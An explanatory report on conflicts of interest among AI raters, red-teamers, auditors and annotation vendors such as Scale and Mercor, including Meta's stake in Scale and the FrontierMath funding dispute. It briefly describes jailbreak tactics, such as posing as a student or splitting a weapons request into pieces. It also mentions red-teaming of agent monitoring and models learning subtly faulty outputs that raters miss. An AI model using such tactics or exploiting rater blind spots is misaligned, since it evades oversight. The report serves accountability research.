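# Independence and conflicts of interest among human raters, red-teamers and auditors of AI systems

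## Who rates, red-teams and audits AI systems, and what does independence mean for them?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on human raters to score the systems' answers, red-teamers to search for harmful behaviour, and auditors to check the companies' safety claims. Developers use these judgments to train their models and decide when to release them, while customers, insurers and governments use them to decide how far to trust the systems. Yet raters, red-teamers and auditors often have ties to the company whose work they judge. The company may choose them, pay them, write their instructions or control their access to the system. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models largely decide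 what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public can read.

### The three jobs

A rater, also called an annotator, labels, scores or compares AI outputs for pay. In a typical task, the rater reads two answers from the same model to a question, such as one about a tax form, and marks the better answer. Many raters get this work through annotation vendors, which recruit them and sell their work to AI developers. Developers use most of these judgments to train models and some to test finished ones.

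Preference data record these choices, showing which answer in each pair the rater judged better. A developer commonly uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. Training adjusts the scores until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. Further training then pushes the main model towards answers with high scores, so the model learns to produce whatever raters consistently reward.

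Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, warn that raters can give good marks to wrong answers when the errors are hard to see, and that a model may then learn to write subtly faulty code or politically slanted text. A rater can honestly miss a security hole in a long program without having any conflict of interest. Conflicts of interest can also cause bad ratings, and the two causes can be impossible to tell apart from the data alone.

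A red-teamer attacks a system to find its faults before somebody else does. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse help with biological weapons. The red-teamer might pose as a student or split the request into harmless-looking pieces, recording every version that gets a usable answer. The developer then fixes the fault and tests again. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes this cycle as one input to the decision on release. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a serious finding can delay or stop a release, so it can cost the developer money. Red-teamers also attack the safeguards around a model. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems and the risk of losing control of them, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming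 part of the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test a model or review the developer's safety evidence. Auditors are outside evaluators that check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or describes the properties of a system or company, from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit may combine the two. The result usually contributes to a public claim of safety. In May 2026, for example, METR published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the risks from AI that automates research and development. Readers without access to the company can compare its account with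 such a review. Much of this work is still closer to expert review than to audit because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, there are no agreed detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced systems.

### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias a person's judgment, whether or not it does. A red-teamer who owns shares in the developer has a conflict of interest even if they report every fault they find, so saying that they have one is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

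People are independent in fact when no compromising influence acts on their judgment, and independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would see them as free of it. They can have one without the other. An evaluator whose sister works for the developer may write an unsparing report that nobody outside believes, while another with no ties to declare may soften a conclusion in the hope of a job. Rules on independence mostly deal with ties because outsiders can see those but not motives. Brundage and colleagues, for example, suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, to avoid "either the appearance or the reality of conflict". Appearance matters because an audit that nobody believes gives no assurance, however honest it was. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration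 (NTIA), likewise calls independence crucial to public trust in the results.

Independent evaluators need the ability to do the work as well as freedom from ties. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when people can use their own judgment about methods and meaning, and can communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. The paper adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests and to keep working over time. Its example is a 2025 joint exercise among government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan researchers contributed substantially, building test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translating test data into Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. However, there is no published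 record of Kenya running the models itself, and it is unclear from the record whether the Kenyan team could have repeated the evaluation alone.

### Developer, contractor and outside party

How independent raters, red-teamers and auditors are likely to be depends first on whom they work for. Developers do much of this work themselves, for good reasons. NTIA observed in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and benefited from better access to relevant material. It also warned that companies may be more forgiving than outsiders when they evaluate themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

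A developer's safety decisions can be compromised even when everyone acts in good faith. The developer competes on speed and market position while also deciding when its own product is too dangerous to sell, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this can pressure safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They also mention groupthink, in which members of close teams keep their doubts private. Some companies have internal audit units that are partly separate from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not count these as independent.

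Contractors are not employed by the AI developer, but the developer still pays for their work. This is true of raters who work through an annotation vendor and of some far more prestigious evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic pays for that work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but it has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

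Those nonprofits are closer to being outside the developer's control, as are government institutes and academics who test products already on the market. Researchers who use only public information may be free of conflicts, but Brundage and colleagues argue that they often cannot see enough to assess the risk. To see more, they need the developer's consent. Kalkar and colleagues therefore distinguish evaluations that a company commissions and pays for from those it only opts into, but conclude that the company controls the terms of both.

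The framework for checking AI systems by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) relies on third parties to prevent conflicts of interest. But Gipiškis and colleagues caution that a conflict can arise even with third-party evaluators if the developer picks them or has close links with them. Readers can therefore learn more about an evaluator's independence from knowing who chose the evaluator, who paid, who granted access and who could hold back the report than from the label "third party".

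### Six kinds of tie

Money is the most obvious of these ties. Many organisations that assess AI are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. Even a fee that does not depend on the verdict can influence an auditor, who, as Brundage and colleagues note, may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favourable finding. The money can also come from other business. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies, and NPR found that the press releases announcing the evaluation partnership did not address the potential conflict.

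An evaluator who used to work for a developer may keep old loyalties or grievances, and one who hopes to work there may avoid antagonizing it. The Argentine news site El Destape reported in *Revelan quiénes integran METR* that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees are also the people most likely to know where to look for problems. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance firm Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of people at AI companies.

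An evaluator who owns shares in the company being assessed has a direct stake in the result, because a damaging report can lower the value of those shares. Brundage and colleagues say that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it, and that former employees of companies not yet publicly traded may find it hard to sell their shares quickly. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators recuse themselves from an assessment if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company.

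An evaluator can depend on an AI company for access even if the company doesn't pay it. METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for the use of their models. NPR reported METR's disclosure that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another, but only the developer of an unreleased model can provide access to it.

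Personal relationships are harder to regulate, and harder to avoid in a small field. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. In the same disclosure, METR said it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

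The last kind, shared outlook, is the most disputed. Evaluators and developers may have read the same books and worry about the same dangers, and so overlook the same things. El Destape pointed to METR donors with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a major risk. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. A shared outlook could bias a finding in either direction, by making an evaluator lenient with a company that talks about safety in familiar terms, or too ready to see catastrophe in an ambiguous test. Kalkar and colleagues treat political and ideological conflicts as a real concern, but say that more research is needed on how to assess them. Shareholdings are much easier to identify, and existing law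 concentrates on ties of that sort. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the US rules for financial auditors define the financial, employment and business relationships that impair independence.

One person can have several of these ties at once. A former employee, for example, may still have both shares in the company and friends who work there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* rejects a blanket ban on people with past connections to a leading developer, because it would probably be impractical and undesirable.

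### A biased person and a biased selection of people

All six ties affect an individual's judgment. The way a group is put together can also bias its findings, even when every member is honest.

In a hypothetical group of 100 raters, 60 sincerely prefer a cautious answer and 40 prefer a confident one. The vendor measures the raters' quality by their agreement with reference answers written by the developer, who prefers confidence. Half of the raters who prefer the cautious answer score badly and get no more work. Among the remaining raters, the confident answer wins 40 to 30, although nobody lied or changed their mind and a conflict-of-interest form would have shown no conflict.

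Developers can filter auditors in the same way. If five honest firms differ on how much evidence of safety is enough, a developer that hires the least demanding one will get a sincere and favourable report. Gipiškis and colleagues gave an early description of this problem for general-purpose AI in a 2024 catalogue of risks for people writing safety standards. They list three conflicts of interest in auditor selection: auditors with close links to the developer, a selection process that lacks independence, and a narrow group of candidates. They worry that developers will pick auditors who are especially favourable to them, and that the public will be misled about a model's capabilities and risks.

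The pool of evaluators can become skewed without anyone intending it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, who must decide which terms they are willing to accept. Evaluators who refuse drop out, so the published reports come only from those who accepted.

Individual conflicts of interest and a slant shared across the pool need different remedies. Recusal removes a person with a known tie, and disclosure warns the reader about it, but neither corrects a pool that leans one way for other reasons. Hiring more people from the same pool evens out individual quirks but leaves the common slant in place. Repeating the work with different raters will produce reassuring agreement if both groups were selected the same way. Exposing the slant requires recruiting people by another route.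 Gipiškis and colleagues accordingly describe giving early access to a group of auditors whom the developer did not select and whose perspectives and interests differ.

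## Where do human raters come from, and who else do they work for?

A handful of annotation vendors supply most of the leading AI developers, which makes it difficult to recruit raters any other way. The vendors compete for the same doctors, lawyers and programmers, and sell to rival companies. A rater can therefore work for several developers within a year, perhaps without knowing which ones.

### From the developer to the rater

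Sometimes more than one company sits between the developer and the rater. Mercor, now one of the largest vendors, began as a recruiter. According to its investor Felicis, it made an early deal to find more than 1,000 engineers for Scale AI, which needed them for work with leading developers. The engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, and Mercor's founders decided to sell to developers directly. Data-labelling firms likewise used recruitment software from Micro1, a smaller rival, to hire annotators before Micro1 entered the business itself, Inc. Russia reports. Scale has used a subsidiary, Remotasks, to manage 240,000 people labelling data in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela, by an undated count from Contrary Research. Each extra layer makes it harder for the developer to know who chose the raters, and for the raters to know whose model they are judging.

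Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). It advertises a network of more than five million experts, but the research firm Sacra estimates that it has hired just over 100,000 contractors to date, with about 30,000 active in a given week. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has hundreds of thousands of gig workers and more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Forbes valued Surge at about $24 billion, as reported in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives Turing's value as $2.2 billion.

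These firms get most of their money from the companies whose models their workers judge. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of a report by The Information. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so its raters' income currently comes overwhelmingly from AI developers. It expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to banks and other large companies.

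Most raters are contractors on hourly pay, with no promise of another project when the current one ends. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to Mercor's figures from job sites, reported by Dagens PS. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25, while licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance get $75 to $200. By October 2026, recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Pay also varies between vendors. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI for work in law, medicine and finance, against $24 at Volga Partners. Advertised rates can overstate actual pay. Dagens PS also reports that one company promised Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn reported pay closer to €3.

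High pay does not necessarily make raters dependent on the work. A doctor with a practice can refuse a dubious instruction more easily than someone with no other income. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes both established professionals and people who turned to Mercor after losing their jobs, including an automotive journalist who had spent months applying for full-time work.

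### From crowds to experts and models

Scale's early contractors mostly labelled text and images. The company later recruited people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees (Metz, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). By June 2025 a single expert annotation could cost up to $100, according to Reuters (*Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025).

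Developers need experts because the models' mistakes have become harder to find. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. This shortage reduces raters' independence. Far fewer people can write a research-level mathematics problem than can label a photograph, so the same specialists are more likely to help train and test several competing models.

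Models also do a growing share of the rating. An expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet, and a language model checks each answer against it. APEX-1, Mercor's ranking of models on professional work, uses this method. Each model answers 400 tasks eight times, and the resulting 3,200 answers would be slow and expensive for lawyers and doctors to grade. *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, from Conversations with Tyler, covers why developers now need rubrics more than raw text.

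It is unclear what share of all ratings now comes from models. At Mercor, at least, most of the money still goes to people, with two thirds of revenue going to contractors. Mercor also spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), but it has only about 400 employees, and contractor pay is a separate and much larger cost. Some contractors have passed their work to a model without permission. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique the AI.

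Automatic grading does not remove an expert's conflict of interest. If a lawyer writes a rubric that rewards the style of one developer's model, the grading model will apply that preference to every answer. The grading model may also come from one of the developers being ranked, which would add another conflict of interest.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

The best-known conflict of interest among annotation vendors began in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which was then supplying Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI as well as Meta. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, roughly double its previous valuation. Meta's shares carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a new unit working on "superintelligence". Wang kept a seat on Scale's board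 and told employees that a few of them would also move to Meta, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, around a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, sources told Reuters that Google intended to leave and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft and xAI were also backing away.

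OpenAI's position was less clear. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first said that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later a spokesperson confirmed to Metz that OpenAI was phasing the work out, but said it had started before the Meta deal because it needed more specialised data. Google, too, had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. The deal probably hastened both departures but was not the only cause of either.

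The customers were worried about leaks. Developers share proprietary data and unreleased products with the vendor so that raters can work on them, and five sources told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans. Whether Scale's raters would start to favour Meta's answers is a separate concern, since either problem could occur without the other. Droege's assurance that Meta would get no preferential access, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), addressed only the leaks.

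Customers have a strong reason to punish a vendor that leaks, because they bear the loss, but much less reason to punish one that flatters their own models in a public ranking. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, said after the deal that neutrality was "no longer optional, it's essential", but the neutrality Turing could sell to Scale's departing customers was mainly freedom from ownership by a rival. Scale's competitors benefited from the split. Handshake, a vendor with a network of PhDs and other experts, said demand had tripled overnight.

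A security breach at Mercor in March 2026 led to a similar reaction. Meta suspended its work with the vendor indefinitely, although Mercor said the effect on data was "very limited", according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers, and Mercor's annualised revenue before paying contractors doubled to $2 billion in four months. So a vendor can lose a very large customer and still grow, at least while expert raters are scarce.

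Scale is still tied to Meta. In a July 2026 press release, Scale AI (2026) named Wang as chairman of its board and said its data supported model development at many of the leading laboratories. But the company is moving away from annotation. Dina (2026) reports in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that its AI applications business is on course to overtake its data business within 18 months.

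Other customers have invested in their vendors on a smaller scale. Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, took part in Mercor's November 2026 funding round. It had been paying Mercor tens of millions of dollars a quarter for training data, and some Mercor employees worked almost entirely on Nvidia's projects, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. Nvidia is now both a customer and a part-owner of a company that ranks AI models, though its stake is far smaller than Meta's in Scale, since the whole round amounted to less than 4% of Mercor's value.

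### Selling training data and ranking the models

Scale also publishes leaderboards, which rank models by their results on its tests. Most of the questions are private, so developers cannot train their models on them. Scale AI's *Leaderboards* describes the results as unbiased and says that the company's private datasets "can't be gamed". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, supported the project when it launched, arguing that private tests are important because companies have an incentive to game public ones.

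Secrecy solves that problem but makes outsiders depend on the vendor's honesty and judgment. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of private rankings, points out that Scale's customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranked. Such a vendor has an incentive to choose questions that suit its clients. Even if it doesn't, its annotators may have written training answers for one of the models and may prefer answers that resemble their own. The critique reproduced this bias in a simulation that used language models in place of people. It does not show that Scale ever favoured a client, but argues that readers cannot rule this out while both the questions and the business relationships are hidden. It recommends that vendors disclose their financial ties to the companies they rank.

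In September 2025 Scale added SEAL Showdown, a public ranking of models based on preferences. Contributors in more than 100 countries vote on which model's answers they prefer. They are unpaid but get free access to models that would normally cost hundreds of dollars a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale says this pool is more representative of ordinary users than the technology enthusiasts who vote on other sites. That may be true, but Scale assembles the pool and also sells human judgments to the developers in the ranking.

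Mercor combines the two businesses more openly. Its *The AI Productivity Index* ranks models on tasks made by lawyers, bankers, consultants and doctors, and the same page offers for sale datasets "built by the same expert network", totalling more than 50,000 tasks. Its second ranking, APEX-Agents, covers longer projects in which a model must find and use files as an office worker would. The paper on that ranking, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026), lists only people writing for Mercor, including Foody.

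Mercor has also shown how much its training data can raise a model's place in Mercor's own ranking. In February, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* on an open model that Applied Compute had trained on almost 2,000 Mercor tasks. The model rose from 17th to fourth overall and ranked first in corporate law, where it completed 26.6% of tasks on the first attempt. In September, Mercor (2026) reported that a larger open model's score on the benchmark rose from about 16% to 27% after similar training on 1,928 tasks.

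Mercor sees these gains as evidence that models learn to do professional work from good expert data. Applied Compute's version did behave differently from the original. It ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19%, and was less likely to get stuck repeating a failed step. But a model could also have learned what Mercor's experts tend to ask and reward. The researchers ran two general academic tests and found no significant change on either, which suggests that the training did little harm elsewhere. Those tests didn't measure whether lawyers outside Mercor's network would be impressed by the model. A test by lawyers recruited separately would help to settle that.

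Outsiders can check some of this, because Mercor has published all the APEX-Agents tasks and the software for running them. They can repeat the scoring and look for slanted rubrics. However, developers can also train on published tasks, which is why Mercor keeps most of APEX-1 private. By late 2026, models from Mercor's large customers were far ahead of Applied Compute's February score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led APEX-Agents with 82.4% on Mercor's overview of its benchmarks, but readers can't see how much Mercor data Google bought.

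### Who paid for FrontierMath

Even the people who write a test may not know who is paying for it. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, to which more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, in a new version of its paper, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark.

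The acknowledgement did not explain what OpenAI had received in return. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known about the connection. Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems or use common online writing tools, in case the questions leaked. The contractor believed most of them expected the questions and answers to stay entirely private and only Epoch to run the test.

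OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and owned them. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

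Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was providing money, and had not named the laboratory. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch later said the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, so the contract does not explain why many of them were not told even that.

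No evidence emerged in this exchange that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that it would not. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Several people replying to the post had a different concern, that a developer with a good test can run it on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on the questions. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about company funding and access to data before they agree to take part.

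### What vetting checks and what it misses

Vendors check raters' skills much more thoroughly than their outside ties. Mercor's applicants take a structured video interview of about 20 minutes with an AI system, which had assessed 468,000 people by February 2025, according to Contrary Research. A small percentage must also share their screens to show their work. Once hired, contractors must install time-tracking software, which Mercor uses to confirm that they are working during the hours they bill and not having a chatbot do the work.

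These checks have gaps. Someone who passes an interview may later rent out the account to somebody else. A knowledgeable applicant can get away with inventing a degree if nobody contacts the university. People can also disguise their location to qualify for work open only to residents of a richer country, and pay differences as large as those on the AITraining.jobs list give them a reason to try. But stricter enforcement can hurt honest workers. Dagens PS describes a complaint on the review site Trustpilot from a worker whose account was closed over alleged cheating, with $3,000 of work unpaid. The worker denied the accusation.

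Identity and credential checks do not show whether a rater owns shares in OpenAI, hopes for a job at Google or spent last month training the model now being tested. Raters who are practising lawyers or bankers may also work for firms that advise or invest in AI companies. Vendors have little commercial reason to ask about these ties, because a developer buying training data mostly needs skill and secrecy, and may see experience on a competitor's project as an advantage. The same experience is a potential conflict of interest when the rater compares the two companies' models. A vendor could find some of these conflicts without asking, since it knows which projects it has paid each contractor to work on.

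Raters can declare a tie to a developer only if they know the developer is involved. The FrontierMath mathematicians could not have declared a tie to Epoch's sponsor, or refused to work for it, while Epoch was withholding the sponsor's name. A vendor that wants to hide its client until work begins could give every applicant the same list of AI companies and ask about ties to each.

Confidentiality agreements also affect what raters can report afterwards. The FrontierMath agreements covered only the problems, according to The Decoder, so they did not stop the contractor from writing about the funding. Wider terms, also covering the client's identity and the instructions, could have kept the arrangement secret for longer. In rating work, such terms could prevent a rater from revealing that the guidelines favoured one company's model. Raters may stay silent even when their contract lets them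 speak, because a vendor can close their account and has little obligation to offer them another project. Some complain on Reddit or Trustpilot instead, but readers there usually cannot see the instructions or ratings in question.

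## Do ratings shift towards the developer that selects and pays the raters?

Ratings depend on who gives them and how the developer words the task. Researchers have measured both effects, and either can shift ratings towards the developer's own preferences. It is still unknown whether raters also favour a developer because it pays them.

### OpenAI's 40 contractors

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still one of the best-documented examples of how a developer chooses its raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates took four tests. In the first, they flagged texts likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and in the second, they ranked several model answers to the same request. OpenAI's researchers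 did both tasks too and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. In the third, candidates wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. In the fourth, they said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

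*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) lists agreement with OpenAI's researchers as one of the four criteria for choosing raters, but two of the four tests measured it. OpenAI had a sensible reason to test for agreement, since someone who misses an obvious insult will disagree with almost any careful reader. But like the vendor's quality score in the earlier example of 100 raters, these tests can also exclude careful people whose taste differs from the developer's.

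The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI then hired a second group, the held-out raters, who did not take the test and produced no training data. They agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't produce a visibly more uniform group, but agreement rates don't measure which answers a group prefers.

The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters. In another test, the researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the groups it was trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. The small drop suggests that the model had learned mostly shared preferences and only a little that was specific to individual raters.

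These results are evidence that InstructGPT did not merely learn the quirks of a few dozen contractors, but they could not detect a preference shared by everyone OpenAI hired. The held-out raters also worked for OpenAI and came from the same vendors as the training raters, and the five-way test compared members of OpenAI's own team with each other. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the people who gave them and the setting of "a paid job" all influenced the ratings, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

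### How much the choice of raters matters

A different group of raters can reverse many individual verdicts without changing the overall ranking of models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the crowdworkers and the experts picked opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs.

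A second dataset more closely resembles a developer and its hired raters, because it includes votes by the researchers who built the test and by experts they recruited. The two groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 pairs. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. In the first dataset, each group had only two people per pair, and across the whole dataset the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time.

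Both datasets ranked six models, and neither ranking changed when Jha switched from one group of raters to the other. The switch typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, too little to close most of the gaps between the models. But gaps are smaller in rankings with more models. Jha calculated that the same shift would change the place of at least one model with a probability of 28% in a ranking of six, 86% in a ranking of ten and more than 99.9% in a ranking of twenty. The top places can be especially easy to change. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' choices, swapped the first and second models. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so random errors would usually have less effect.

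Jha suggests, but did not test, that reward models may be more exposed than rankings because they learn from individual verdicts and not just the average.

Selecting raters by a seemingly neutral criterion can change a group's overall judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing purely random noise should have little effect on averages, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in a particular direction. Nobody in this study selected raters for agreement with a developer, so it shows how large a selection effect can be, but not that selection favours developers.

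Raters are also less consistent than a strict agreement test requires. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which would fail a 75% agreement cutoff even though they were compared only with themselves. They were choosing the reply they personally would rather receive, so some inconsistency is unsurprising. A developer who applies such a cutoff to a task like this selects raters partly for luck and partly for shared taste.

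### Instructions

OpenAI guided its raters through written instructions, feedback on particular examples and informal conversations, according to its own summary of the project. It told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. A rater could therefore rank the same two answers differently in the two phases without changing their mind about either.

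Ouyang and colleagues also instructed raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions with clear answers, but they did not test the idea.

An experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) isolated the effect of wording by giving all participants the same training and varying only the question they answered. One version encouraged them to prefer behaviour that had collected more reward, and another to prefer behaviour closer to the best possible decisions. A control group answered a question designed to be neutral. Systems trained on the steered answers, using the theory of preference that the question had encouraged, reached near-optimal behaviour more often than systems trained on the control group's answers. The researchers intended the steering as an improvement, because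 it made people's choices fit the training method's assumptions better. But it also means that whoever writes the question can shift the answers without replacing any raters.

Raters are expected to follow instructions, and a developer that wants a cautious assistant can reasonably pay them to score caution. The scores become misleading if the developer then presents them as evidence that the public prefers its model. For example, if the guidelines favour answers that begin with a clarifying question, a model trained under those guidelines will do well with raters who apply them, while a competitor's model will lose points under a rule the competitor has never seen.

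### Rewards for agreement and the fear of losing work

Teams that manage raters commonly judge quality by how often raters agree. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Several interviewees knew that raters can agree on a wrong label because they share a misunderstanding, but felt they needed high agreement to convince others that their data were sound. Few checked whether the same rater would give the same answer twice.

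Some projects pay annotators for agreeing with each other. *CMHG* (2025), a dataset of headlines in minority languages of China, paid annotators 0.25 yuan for a score on the same side as the majority's and another 0.25 yuan if it was also close to the average. If an annotator thinks a headline is bad but is 80% confident that the majority will call it good, they can expect to earn an average of 0.05 yuan from the first payment by answering honestly and 0.20 yuan by conforming, so they do best by predicting the other annotators' opinions.

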